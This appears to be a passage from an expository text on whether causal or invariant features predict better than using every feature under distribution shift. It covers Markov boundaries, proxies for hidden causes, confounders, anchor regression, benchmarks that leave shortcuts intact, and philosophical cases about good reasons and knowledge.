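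Nastl and Hardt say their findings do not contradict causal theory. The theory guarantees the lowest worst-case error when the features include every causal parent of the label and new environments change only the features. They conclude that ordinary tables of data rarely meet these conditions. Their groups of features also only approximate the true causes, since they are limited to what the surveys and hospitals recorded, and hidden variables may affect both the features and the label. Nastl and Hardt leave open whether causal methods would do better on other tables or other kinds of data, but think it is now up to supporters of these methods to find real datasets where they succeed. The next chapter examines how hidden causes and benchmark design may explain the results.

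### If someone knew the causal graph

A researcher who knew the whole causal graph could use the label's *Markov boundary* instead of its causes alone. The Markov boundary is the smallest set of features that carries all the information in the table about the label. It consists of the label's causes, its effects, and the other causes of those effects. In the flu example, the boundary contains contact with an infected person, fever, and fever medicine. The medicine doesn't affect whether someone has flu, but knowing whether they took it helps to interpret a normal temperature.

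In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary*, Wan, Gorantla and colleagues (2026) tested whether this set improves prediction. They generated 3,450 artificial datasets from known causal graphs, with 40 to 1,000 features and 1,000 records each. They trained six types of model on all the features, then again on only the true boundary.

The full table contains the same information, so with unlimited data the two should do equally well. With limited data, every unnecessary feature adds some error, because the model has to estimate its weight. For ordinary linear regression with n records and p features that include the boundary, the expected extra error is

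σ²p / (n − p − 1)

where σ² is the variance of the noise in the label. With 1,000 records, 200 features add about 25 percent to the unavoidable error, while a boundary of 20 features adds about 2 percent.

The true boundary helped, though much less for models that already select features on their own. The table shows the median reduction in error for three of the models. Ridge regression is a linear method that shrinks its weights, XGBoost combines many decision trees, and TabPFN is a neural network already trained on millions of artificial tables. The last two columns show the results when an algorithm called Grow-Shrink estimated the boundary from the data.

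| Model | Reduction in error with the true boundary | Tasks improved by the estimated boundary, 40 features | Tasks improved by the estimated boundary, 200 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 35% | 48.6% | 98.9% |
| TabPFN | 12% | 20.7% | 37.4% |
| XGBoost | 4% | 48.6% | 77.9% |

With 200 features, the boundary estimated by Grow-Shrink usually helped two of the three models, so Wan and colleagues are too pessimistic there when they conclude that estimated boundaries rarely beat the full table. Their conclusion is right for TabPFN, the third model, and for the other two algorithms, which they tried with fewer features. One of those algorithms, HITON-MB, never improved TabPFN's predictions on more than 5 percent of tasks. None of the algorithms could handle more than about 200 features within the computing budget, but the true boundary helps most in larger tables.

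In every comparison that Wan and colleagues report, leaving out a feature that belongs to the boundary did more harm than adding one that doesn't. For TabPFN, they expected a selection to beat using every feature only if it included at least about 80 percent of the boundary. A cautious selection, such as Nastl and Hardt's causal group, is likely to include less than that, because it deliberately excludes effects.

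This study's training and test data came from the same distribution, so it provides no direct evidence about new environments. It shows that accurate causal knowledge can improve predictions even when the distribution stays the same, but the useful set of features includes effects of the label.

### Where causal or invariant features did better

Some results on real data do favour invariance. Lin and colleagues' method beat ERM by about eight points at identifying land cover in Africa, and Chen and colleagues' graph method beat it by about two points on average across seven datasets. Nastl and Hardt also mention promising results by Salaudeen and Koyejo (2024) on Terra Incognita and on a version of PACS with a spurious feature.

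They also cite two medical cases. One is a 1990s study that used records from 78 American hospitals to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that doctors could treat low-risk patients at home. Patients with asthma died less often than others because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A model that uses asthma as a sign of low risk is accurate for patients in hospital, but it would recommend sending asthmatics home, where they wouldn't get the treatment that kept them alive. Testing the model on held-out data from the same hospitals can't reveal the problem. However, this is an argument about what would happen, with no measured gain from a causal model.

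In the other case, Nestor and colleagues (2019) trained models on intensive-care records from 2001 and 2002 and tested them on later years. When the hospital changed its computer system in 2008, the recorded measurements changed and the models became much less accurate. Models still performed well if experts had first grouped the various measurements of the same bodily quantity. Nastl and Hardt say this may count as support for causal modelling if the groups reflect causal relations. It is at least as good an example of human judgment improving predictions, since experts, not a test of invariance, decided which measurements belonged together.

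Kostin and colleagues calculate how large a change has to be before invariant features win. In their example, loosely based on skin cancer, the label is the sum of two causes and some noise. Each of two symptoms is the label plus noise, and all the noise has variance 1. In a new population, both causes and the first symptom shift upward by an amount t, but the second symptom still depends on the label in the same way. The mean squared errors of linear models trained on the old population are:

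| Features | Error | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 1/3 + t²/9 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.78 | 1.33 |
| Both causes and the stable symptom | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both causes | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| First cause only | 2 + t² | 2.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 | 11.00 |

Using all the features predicts best until t reaches about 1.2. Using only the two causes doesn't predict better than using all the features until t reaches about 2.4, or almost two and a half standard deviations of the noise. Nastl and Hardt also found in simulations that causal features predict better only after a strong shift.

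The last row shows what ICP would select if the training environments differed only in the first cause. The selection is correct, because it includes only a real cause, but it predicts worse than any other row at every value of t. IRM and V-REx would use all four features in this case, so they offer no protection either.

Kostin and colleagues then consider the case where a few labelled examples from the new population are available. Their procedure trains a separate model on the old data for each promising set of features, then uses the new examples to discard the models that do badly. If none is good enough, it uses a model trained only on the new examples. They prove that the number of new examples the procedure needs is roughly proportional to 1/Δ, where Δ is the difference in error between the good models and the bad ones, and that no method can avoid this requirement. The procedure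 needs few examples when the shift is large, because the bad models are then easy to identify.

In simulations with medium shifts, four labelled examples were often too few, and eight did much better. Knowing part of the causal graph also reduced the error by shortening the list of candidates. With large shifts, the procedure found the best stable set even when it started from every possible combination of features. This gives some support to the view that prediction is enough, since a few labelled patients from Indiana could partly replace a causal theory.

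They also tried the procedure on two real systems. One was a laboratory device with light sources and sensors, in which experimenters can change one part at a time. The other was a set of ten human genes, with the activity of one as the label and the activity of the other nine as features. ICP's test rejected every set of genes, which Kostin and colleagues attribute to unobserved variables that affect several genes at once, so they had to start from all 512 possible sets and use the labelled examples to choose among them.

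## Why using every feature often wins

Nastl and Hardt found that models using every feature predicted best, even in new environments. There are at least five possible explanations, and several may be right at once. Each has a consequence that researchers could check.

| Possible explanation | What we should then see |
|---|---|
| Other features stand in for causes that nobody recorded | Those features help less once someone records the missing causes |
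| A hidden cause of both the features and the label changes between environments | The label's relation to its recorded causes changes too, so even these causes fail an invariance test |
| The changes between environments are mild | Causal features win once the changes are large enough |
| The benchmarks don't disturb the spurious features | Causal features win on test data where the spurious features mislead |
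| The training data are varied enough for ordinary training to drop spurious features | ERM does worse when its training environments are fewer or more alike |

If using every feature wins because some causes are hidden, even a careful list of the known causes won't be enough for a model to predict well. If it wins because the changes tested were mild or the benchmarks too easy, causal features could still be the safer choice where a large change is possible.

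### Proxies for causes nobody recorded

Few tables contain every cause of a label. A *proxy* is a feature that carries information about an unrecorded cause, as a laboratory measurement can for the state of an organ that nobody observes directly. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, give a small example:

- Y = C₁ + C₂ + noise
- X = C₁ − C₂ + noise

C₁, C₂ and both noise terms are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. C₁ and C₂ cause the label Y, but the table doesn't include C₁. X has no effect on Y.

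With C₂ alone, the best prediction of Y is C₂ itself. The error is then C₁ plus the noise in Y, so the mean squared error is 2. If we also have X, we can compute X + C₂, which equals C₁ plus noise of variance 1. The best guess for C₁ is half of that sum, so the best prediction of Y is C₂ + (X + C₂)/2, and the mean squared error falls to 1.5.

The next table shows what happens to these two rules in a new environment. We calculated the figures directly from the equations, and they are not results from the paper. We assumed that both rules were fitted before the environment changed.

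| Change in the new environment | Error with C₂ alone | Error with C₂ and X |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1.5 |
| Noise of variance v added to C₂ | 2 | 1.5 |
| Noise of variance v added to X | 2 | 1.5 + v/4 |
| Noise of variance v added to C₁ | 2 + v | 1.5 + v/4 |
| Mean of C₁ moves by δ | 2 + δ² | 1.5 + δ²/4 |

Only noise in X itself can make the proxy harmful, and only when v exceeds 2, twice the variance of X's original noise. When the hidden cause moves, the proxy becomes more valuable, because X moves with C₁ and C₂ does not. Zuo and Wang found the same pattern in simulations where the training data already included such changes. Using X reduced the error except when they disturbed X strongly.

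An invariance test does badly here if the mean of C₁ differs between the training environments. The average of Y given its recorded cause, C₂, then differs too, even though the process that produces Y is the same everywhere. The average given both C₂ and X also differs, so no set of features passes the test. If a method then always predicts the overall average of Y, its error is at least 1 higher than that of the rule based on C₂.

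Zuo and Wang propose choosing features separately for each new environment. Their method fits one model for each set of features on the pooled training data. It then learns to predict which model will do best in an environment from summaries of the inputs, such as their variances and correlations. It doesn't need labels from the new environment, but the proxy must fail in some of the training environments.

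They also prove that no such method can always choose correctly. Adding noise of variance 4 to X has the same effect on the distribution of C₂ and X as adding it to C₁. By the formulas in the table, if the noise is added to X, the error is 2.5 with X and 2 without it. If the noise is added to C₁, the error is 2.5 with X and 6 without it. Someone who sees only the inputs can't tell whether to drop X. They need some labels, or to know what changed, for example that the laboratory bought a new instrument.

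Zuo and Wang tried the method on two real datasets. One has 17,379 hourly records of bicycle hire in Washington, D.C., with each day as an environment and four weather variables as features. The other has census records from the American states and Puerto Rico, used to predict the logarithm of a person's income. The table gives mean squared errors.

| Method | Bicycle hire | Income |
|---|---|---|
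| ICP | 47.44 | Too many features to run |
| Ordinary regression on every feature | 35.08 | 0.6165 |
| Zuo and Wang's choice of features | 33.78 | 0.6140 |
| Regression in which every coefficient can vary with the environment | 30.37 | 0.6134 |

ICP never selected any features for bicycle hire, so it predicted the same average for every hour. The new method did somewhat better than ordinary regression on bicycle hire, but the differences for income are small compared with the variation between groups of states. A regression with fully adjustable coefficients did best on both datasets, though it is riskier. When Zuo and Wang gave it a cruder summary of each state, its average error for income rose to 1.18, mainly because its error for Alaska was 24.11, compared with 0.78 for ordinary regression. Alaska's summary was far outside the range of the training states, so the method had to extrapolate.

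The bicycle data would allow a more direct test of the explanation. The records include the hour of the day, which obviously affects demand, but all of these models used only the weather. Adding the hour would show whether some weather variables had been acting as proxies for it.

A feature affected by the label can also make up for unrecorded causes. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) gives an example in which a yes-or-no label depends on ten recorded causes and one hidden factor. A feature W reflects the hidden factor accurately in two training environments but is useless in a new one. Another feature, Z, copies the label nine times out of ten in every environment and otherwise copies W.

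- The rule based on the ten causes is wrong 20 percent of the time everywhere.
- The rule based on the causes and W is wrong at most 4 percent of the time in training, but about half the time in the new environment.
- The rule based on Z alone is wrong 3 to 5 percent of the time everywhere.

Z predicts best in the new environment, although it is an effect of the label and a test for causal parents would exclude it. But the example doesn't support using every feature, because including W makes a rule predict badly. Z is safe to use because the process producing it stays the same. Jalaldoust and colleagues assume this in their example, but someone with real data would have to find out whether it holds.

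### When a hidden cause shifts

In Zuo and Wang's example, the hidden cause is independent of the recorded one. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) considers a *hidden confounder*, an unrecorded variable that affects both the features and the label. For instance, a state's economic policies may affect both how much a household earns and whether it receives food stamps. The paper argues that such confounders are common in real tables and that environments often differ mainly in how the confounders are distributed.

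A confounder can reverse the apparent relation between a feature and the label, an effect known as Simpson's paradox. Suppose Y = X − 2U, where the hidden U is 0 in one environment and 10 in another, and X varies around U. Within each environment, Y rises by 1 when X rises by 1. But X and Y are both around 0 in the first environment, while in the second they are around 10 and −10, so a line through the pooled data slopes down.

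In a simulation of this kind, Reddy and colleagues found that ordinary regression learned the wrong direction, and that IRM, V-REx and GroupDRO behaved similarly. Regression learned the right direction when they added summaries of X in each environment, such as its mean and spread. In the example above, the mean of X reveals U, so the rule "X minus twice the mean of X" works in both environments and in new ones. Adding a proxy for U further improved the predictions in the simulation. Methods such as IRM are designed to find a single rule that works everywhere, but here the model needs information about the environment its data come from.

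They also give a general argument for learning relations specific to each environment. They measure how much information a model's predictions contain about the label. They argue that, with a hidden confounder, this equals the information the features give about the label *within* each environment, minus whatever the predictions fail to use. A model should therefore learn the relations within each environment as well as it can.

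The argument depends on two inequalities that don't always hold. In the pneumonia data from the first chapter, a mark that identifies the hospital is very informative in the pooled data but doesn't help predict which patients within a hospital are ill. The claimed equality rules out such a large difference between pooled data and individual environments. The simulation shows that environment-specific relations can be necessary, but I don't think the theorem shows that they always are.

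Reddy and colleagues tested several methods on eight of the tables that Nastl and Hardt had used, with the same groups of features. Here is their average accuracy, in percent, in new environments:

| Method | Causal features | Arguably causal features | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| Ordinary neural network | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
| GroupDRO | 69.6 | 73.5 | 72.3 |
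| IRM | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 |
| V-REx | 56.6 | 63.5 | 63.1 |

These are averages over five random choices of settings, which puts methods that need careful tuning at a disadvantage, so the comparison between columns is more useful. For XGBoost, moving from the causal features to the arguably causal ones added almost 7 points, while adding all the rest gained only 0.3. For three of the five methods, the remaining features slightly reduced accuracy. Most of the benefit of using every feature therefore seems to come from features that plausibly affect the label.

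The direct evidence for hidden confounders in these tables is weak. Reddy and colleagues estimated how much the distributions of the features and the label, and the relations between them, differ across environments. All the estimates were above zero, which they take as a sign of hidden confounding. But seven of the eight estimates for the change in the label's relation to the features are around 2. These can't be literal amounts of information, because a yes-or-no label can carry at most one bit.

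Even a correct estimate would leave other explanations open. States have their own eligibility rules for food stamps, so two households with identical incomes can get different answers in different states. These rules change how the label arises, even if no hidden variable affects income. An invariance test would reject income as a feature whether the cause was a hidden confounder or a difference in rules. To distinguish the two, researchers would have to record the suspected confounder and see whether the relation becomes stable once a model accounts for it.

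### Mild changes and anchor regression

Causal coefficients have the lowest worst-case error if the features can change by any amount, but most new hospitals or states differ from the old ones by a limited amount. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, developed a method for the cases in between. Their main example has four variables:

- A is 1 or −1, with equal probability
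- H ← noise
- X ← A + H + noise
- Y ← X + 2H + noise

All the noise has variance 1, and H is hidden. A is the *anchor*, a recorded variable that no other variable in the system affects. It could mark which of two laboratories produced a record. Raising X by 1 raises Y by 1, so the causal coefficient is 1. Ordinary regression gives a coefficient of 5/3 because X tends to be high when H is high, and a high H also raises Y.

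Anchor regression splits each prediction error into a part that the anchor explains and a part that it doesn't. When the anchor marks the environment, the explained part is the average error in that environment. The method then chooses the coefficients that

minimize E[(unexplained part)²] + γ · E[(explained part)²]

where γ (gamma) is a number that the analyst chooses. With γ = 1, the two terms add up to the ordinary mean squared error, so the method is ordinary regression. A larger γ puts more weight on removing errors that are systematic within an environment. In this example, the coefficient moves from 5/3 towards the causal value of 1 as γ grows.

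Rothenhäusler and colleagues proved that, for linear models, this quantity equals the largest mean squared error over future changes that are in the same directions as the ones the anchor produced in training and up to √γ times as large. With γ = 5, the coefficient in the example is 9/7, which is the best choice if X can shift by up to about 2.24.

To see what this protection costs, suppose that a fixed value t replaces A in a new environment. From the equations, a rule that predicts bX has the mean squared error

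(1 − b)²(t² + 1) + (3 − b)² + 1

which gives these values:

| Coefficient b | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 3 | t = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5/3 (ordinary regression) | 3.22 | 3.67 | 5.00 | 7.22 | 10.33 |
| 9/7 (anchor regression, γ = 5) | 4.02 | 4.10 | 4.35 | 4.76 | 5.33 |
| 1 (causal) | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

The causal rule has the same error however far X shifts, but ordinary regression has lower error until the shift is twice as large as any in training, and anchor regression has lower error than the causal rule until the shift is about 3.5 times as large.

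The causal coefficient can also predict worse than ordinary regression, however large the change is. If the hidden H shifts by t while A is 0, the error is 5 + 4t² for the causal rule and about 3.22 + 1.78t² for ordinary regression. Rothenhäusler and colleagues found the same in a similar example. The causal rule's guarantee covers changes in X but not changes in the hidden variable. Anchor regression can give some protection against hidden-variable changes if the anchor affected the hidden variable in training, even though the data may then not determine the causal coefficient.

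An analyst still has to choose γ, which sets how large a future change to prepare for. One way is to test on held-out environments, as Zuo and Wang did with the bicycle data. They got γ = 1 every time, so anchor regression did almost exactly what ordinary regression did. This fits the view that changes in real data are often too mild for protection to improve predictions, at least within two years in one city. But it isn't evidence about changes larger than those two years included.

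Mild changes could also explain Nastl and Hardt's results, but a single new environment per task can't show how large a change would reverse the ranking. A better test would use a series of environments increasingly unlike the training data. If causal features never predicted as well as the full set, hidden causes would be the more likely explanation.

### Benchmarks that leave shortcuts intact

The size of a change may matter less than how it affects the spurious features. For example, a model that detects collapsed lungs by the chest drains used to treat them can do well at any hospital that uses drains, so a test there wouldn't reveal the problem.

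Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that most popular benchmarks have this flaw. The warning sign is *accuracy on the line*, a pattern where models that are more accurate on familiar data are also more accurate on new data. If the new environment reversed a spurious correlation, models that relied on it more would tend to do better on familiar data and worse on new data, so the two accuracies shouldn't rise together. The researchers derive the conditions under which a change of environment exposes a model's reliance on spurious features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they examined showed this pattern.

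An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, states one such condition more concretely. The non-causal features must either have a reversed relation to the label in the test environment or be much noisier there. Colored MNIST meets this condition by reversing the relation between colour and label. In Zuo and Wang's example, adding noise with variance above 2 to X is enough. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues suggest finding real cases by looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic.

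A benchmark without accuracy on the line may still be testing something other than spurious features. *Accuracy on the wrong line* reports that mislabelled training data and irrelevant features can together make accuracy on new data fall as accuracy on familiar data rises.

A benchmark can also be sound for only some of its examples. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds or thousands of models per dataset and recorded which test examples each model got right. They searched for the largest group of test examples on which models with higher ordinary accuracy did worse. They counted a group only if the correlation between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on the group was −0.3 or lower.

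| Dataset | Task | Test examples | Largest group found | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Any abnormal finding | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments | Toxic online comments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon, hospital 5 | Tumours in tissue slides | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS | Objects in photographs | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon, hospital 4 | Tumours in tissue slides | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
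| Terra Incognita | Animals in camera-trap pictures | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS | Objects in sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

The correlation was 0.86 on the full set of chest X-rays but −0.60 on the group of 55,000. In one smaller group from Terra Incognita, the animals were often partly hidden or photographed in infrared, while the pictures outside the group looked more like the training data, with centred animals in daylight.

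The search looks for groups with this pattern, so finding some is not surprising. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues therefore used one set of models to find each group and another to measure the correlation. The pattern weakened but remained when the two sets had different network designs. Random groups kept the positive correlation. Groups of the most often misclassified examples had a correlation near zero, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the result.

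Mistaken test labels can also produce a negative correlation, because a better model will more often give the right answer on those examples and be marked wrong. Testing the hardest examples doesn't fully rule this out. In the X-ray data, the group differed from the rest in sex, race, medical devices and certain lung conditions, but the researchers didn't identify a shortcut. They point out that some shortcuts may be impossible for people to see or describe.

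Someone who thinks that prediction is enough could also argue that if natural changes of environment rarely disturb the so-called spurious features, then these features are reliable in practice, and a benchmark is accurate when it shows this. Selecting only the benchmarks on which ordinary training struggles would make causal methods look better than they are in most new settings. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues reply to a version of this objection that a correlation can hold on average and still harm a particular group. Their example is the link between gender and occupation, which appears in both training and test data and can distort recommendations for people who don't fit it.

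Both sides have a point, because they want benchmarks for different purposes. A hospital checking how a model will do on its next thousand patients needs test data that resemble those patients, while a researcher checking whether a method removes shortcuts needs data in which shortcuts fail. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article about the work by Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, notes that they also warn against averaging across datasets. An average over one dataset of each kind would not show how well the model will do on the hospital's patients or whether the method removes shortcuts.

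### When the training data are varied

ERM may also do well because its training data already contain the variety that invariance methods look for. Zheng and Teng (2026), in *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction*, argue that ERM approaches an invariant rule as the differences between training environments grow. Their example has the same structure as the virus example, with a cause of the label and an effect of it. If the label's own noise has variance b and the noise in the effect has variance c, then ordinary regression puts this weight on the effect:

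b / (b + c)

When c is much larger than b, the weight is close to zero, and the rule uses almost nothing but the cause.

To test this, Zheng and Teng compared three training environments, with c equal to 1, 2 and 3, against thirty, with c running from 1 to 30, keeping b at 1 throughout. If we pool the data, the weight depends on the average of c, so it is 1/3 with three environments and about 0.06 with thirty. But thirty identical environments with c = 15.5 would also give about 0.06, so variety itself makes no difference here. ERM moves towards the cause because the effect is a poor guide on average.

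Varying the wrong thing across environments can do harm. In the example that introduced IRM, the environments differ in b, the noise in the label. Adding an environment with a very large b would make ERM rely even more on the feature that the label causes.

Zheng and Teng also prove two general theorems, but these don't support their conclusion. The theorems assume that the difference between environments is below some ceiling, and their error bound shrinks as the ceiling rises. Anyone can therefore tighten the bound without changing the data by picking a higher ceiling, up to a limit set by the number of environments. The result also applies to any estimate, including one that ignores the data.

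Their results on Colored MNIST are easier to interpret. They report that models did better in the test environment when colour matched the label 90 and 50 percent of the time in the two training environments, instead of 90 and 80 percent. Colour then predicts the label correctly 70 percent of the time on average and shape 75 percent, so the most accurate rule for the pooled data now follows shape.

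The same calculation explains an older result. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) describes the effect of adding a third training environment to Colored MNIST. When colour matched the label 70 percent of the time in the added environment, ordinary methods still did badly on a test where colour was reversed. When it matched only 20 percent of the time, their accuracy in the worst environment came much closer to their accuracy in the others. Across the three training environments, colour matches the label 80 percent of the time on average in the first case and about 63 percent in the second, so shape is the better guide only in the second.

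ERM can therefore drop a spurious feature without knowing which environment each example came from, as long as the pooled data contain enough cases in which the feature misleads. Many current image models are trained on web collections that probably include plenty of cows away from pastures, which may partly explain why ordinary training does so well on photographs. Varied data wouldn't help with a shortcut that is reliable throughout the training data.

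Some evidence suggests that variety can also help with shortcuts that a model hasn't met in training. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), researchers took two models that answer questions about images, trained them further on examples in which a spurious cue misleads, and tested them on kinds of cue left out of that training. Accuracy on the unfamiliar kinds rose as the researchers replaced more of the ordinary examples with misleading ones that covered more kinds of cue. Accuracy on ordinary images fell, and the researchers suggest that the models had been relying on shortcuts to do well on them.

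## Whether a stable feature is a good reason

Suppose all the problems in the last few chapters were solved, so that the data were unlimited, nobody disputed the environments, and the method always found the features whose relation to the label is the same everywhere. These still might not be the features people have in mind when they say that a model is right for the right reasons. The test would reject some very good reasons and accept some very bad ones.

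### Causes, stable relations and evidence

Arguments about good features often run together three standards:

- **Causing the label.** Changing the feature, and nothing else, would change the label.
- **Being stably related to the label.** The label has the same distribution given the feature in every environment.
- **Being good evidence for the label.** Learning the feature's value should change how likely we think the label is.

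| Feature and label | Causes the label? | Stable? | Good evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with an infected person, for flu | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Having lungs, for pneumonia | Yes | Yes | No, because every patient has them |
| Fever, for flu | No | Not if only some households take fever medicine | Yes |
| Brightness of a clear night, for the tide | No | Yes | Yes |
| Metal token, for pneumonia | No | No | Yes, in a mix of patients from both hospitals |

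ICP and IRM both test for stability, but they handle the passing sets of features differently. ICP favours causes over evidence, which is why it dropped the informative test reading in the virus example. IRM picks the most accurate of the stable rules, so evidence counts only once a rule is stable. It identifies the causes only if the environments include enough different interventions. Neither method directly checks whether changing a feature would change the label.

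### Fever in two towns

Fever can't meet the causal standard, because it is an effect of flu, but it is still a good reason to suspect flu. Whether fever is a stable predictor of flu depends on the place.

Suppose two towns each have 200 people, 100 of whom have flu. Without medicine, 80 of the people with flu and 10 of the others would have a fever. In the first town, nobody takes fever medicine. In the second, half of each group takes it, and it always removes the fever. The table shows the share of people who have flu, given what a doctor knows about them.

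| What the doctor knows | First town | Second town |
|---|---|---|
| Fever | 89% | 89% |
| No fever | 18% | 39% |
| No fever, no medicine taken | 18% | 18% |
| No fever, medicine taken | No such people | 50% |

A fever is equally strong evidence of flu in both towns. Only the meaning of a normal temperature changes, but fever still fails the invariance test because the relation has to hold for every value of the feature. A doctor in the second town would still take the patient's temperature, but would also ask whether they had taken anything to lower it. The last two rows of the table show why that works.

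The medicine doesn't help to predict flu on its own, because half of those who take it have flu and so do half of those who don't. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) call a feature like this a *suppressor*, meaning that it is unrelated to the label but affects another feature that the label also affects. Fever alone is unstable and the medicine alone is uninformative, but together they are stable and informative. So it makes little sense to ask whether a single feature is a good reason without saying which other features the model is given.

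IRM could find this pair, but ICP would return no features, because flu is equally common in both towns and so the empty set passes the invariance test. If flu were more common in one town, the pair would fail too, as the lung shadow failed in an earlier chapter.

### Moonlight

The link between tides and bright nights, from the first chapter, is the opposite case. It is very stable but not causal, because both depend on the moon's phase. Tides are largest at full moon, when nights are brightest, and at new moon, when nights are darkest. They are smallest at half-moon. Bell and Wang contrast this with a correlation between the moon's phase and air quality that appears in one sample by chance and disappears in the next. An invariance test would reject the air-quality correlation but not the tidal one.

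ICP could even return brightness as a cause of the tides. Suppose nobody recorded the moon's phase, but brightness on clear nights indicates it exactly. Suppose also that one team measured tides mostly around full moon and another mostly around half-moon. The size of the tides then differs between the two sets of records, so the empty set of features fails the invariance test, while brightness passes. ICP's guarantee about causes doesn't cover this case, because the phase is a hidden variable that affects both the feature and the label.

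Whether brightness is a poor reason to predict a high tide depends on what someone wants to know. It is a good guide for a sailor without a tide table, but nobody can raise the tide by floodlighting the harbour. Floodlights would also destroy the correlation, so brightness fails the test if the environments include a floodlit harbour. Arjovsky and colleagues' full theory includes every intervention of this kind, so only causes pass. But that also excludes fever and every other symptom as predictors of illness. If we narrow the range of environments so that fever passes, moonlight can pass too.

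### An injustice found everywhere

Stable correlations can also come from the way people treat each other. Bell and Wang point out that most nurses in the world are women and most chief executives of large American companies are men. An image generator that draws nurses as women and executives as men reproduces real and lasting patterns, but critics can reasonably object that it reinforces stereotypes. The researchers who build it have to decide whether it should represent the world as it is or as it could be.

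A harder example comes from the philosopher Joshua Knobe. Knobe, in *Woodward on Invariance across Background Conditions*, imagines a woman called Samantha, whose society denies schooling to people with dark skin. The probability that a person can read is

0.9 − 0.85 · R · G

where R is 1 if the society is racist and 0 if it isn't, and G is 1 if the person has genes for dark skin and 0 otherwise. In a racist society, 5 percent of people with dark skin can read, compared with 90 percent of everyone else.

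If every region is racist, these percentages are the same in all of them, so skin colour passes an invariance test. ICP would also return it as a cause of illiteracy if some regions had more dark-skinned people than others. That is correct in a minimal sense, because a person with different genes would have gone to school. Unlike moonlight, skin colour therefore meets all three standards, but it is still an appalling reason to refuse Samantha a place at school.

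A charity could use the same correlation to decide where to offer reading classes. The wrong is in the decision to refuse her, and statistics about skin colour and literacy can't show that. A school that turned away children because a model predicted they would never learn to read would also help make the predictions true.

In a reply to Knobe, Woodward agrees that most people would resist saying that Samantha's genes cause her illiteracy. Woodward's explanation is that the relation is not very invariant, since it would disappear in a society without racism. But if no such society exists, no dataset can include one, so somebody has to think of it. Knobe reports experiments suggesting that people's values influence which possibilities they think of. The chance that someone thinks of a possibility x is roughly proportional to

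F(x) · e^(V(x)/t)

where F(x) is how frequent the person believes x to be, V(x) is how good they think it would be, and a larger t makes its value matter less. In the example, a racist society is 99 times as likely as one without racism. By this formula, people would still think of both equally often if the difference in value were about 4.6 times t.

Woodward accepts that moral values influence which changes people consider, but holds that whether a relation would survive a given change is an objective matter. The same distinction between choosing a question and choosing its answer came up earlier with the choice of environments.

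### Right by luck

Philosophers have long asked when a true belief is held for a good enough reason to count as knowledge. A common answer was that the person must be justified in holding it. *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (Gettier, 1963) gives two counterexamples. In one, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith gets the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his own pocket. His belief was justified, but it was true by luck, so he didn't know it. A classifier that correctly labels a cow because of the grass behind it is also right by luck.

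In *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge*, Goldman (1976) describes a case closer to the invariance problem. Henry is driving through the countryside, sees a barn in good light and tells his son it is a barn. He doesn't know that he has just entered a district full of papier-mâché façades that look exactly like barns from the road. The barn he is looking at happens to be real. Goldman thinks most people would deny that Henry knows it is a barn.

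In the terms of this debate, the districts are environments, the label is whether something is a barn, and the feature is how it looks. With made-up numbers, this is how many of the objects that look like barns really are barns:

| What Henry checks | Ordinary district | District with façades |
|---|---|---|
| The front | 100 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
| The front and the back | 100 of 100 | 1 of 1 |

The front passes an invariance test on data from ordinary districts alone. It fails once we add the district with façades, but the front and back together still pass. With that district included, the result matches Goldman's view that Henry's reason wasn't good enough, even though his answer was right.

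Goldman had earlier proposed that a person knows something only if the fact itself caused the belief. Henry meets that condition, because the barn caused his belief that it was a barn. Goldman therefore proposed that a person must be able to distinguish the truth from the relevant alternatives, but doesn't have to know how they do it. Someone who can reliably tell identical twins apart may know which twin is in front of them without knowing which cues they use. That supports letting a model use an X-ray texture that no radiologist has noticed, as long as the texture reliably distinguishes ill patients from healthy ones.

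It is hard to say which alternatives are relevant. Goldman asks whether Henry would still know if the only façades were in Sweden, or if a single one had once stood there. That amounts to asking whether Sweden belongs among the environments. A sceptic who suggests that an evil demon may be deceiving Henry adds an environment in which no feature works, much like an attacker who can repaint a whole photograph. Goldman was attracted to the view that Henry's situation doesn't settle which alternatives count, but left the question open.

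*The Real Guide to Fake Barns* (Gendler and Hawthorne, 2005) suggests that the ordinary concept of knowledge may never have supported a stable verdict that Henry doesn't know he is seeing a barn. If this is right, the invariance test's agreement with Goldman is weak evidence that it captures what people mean by a good reason.

### Safety and invariance

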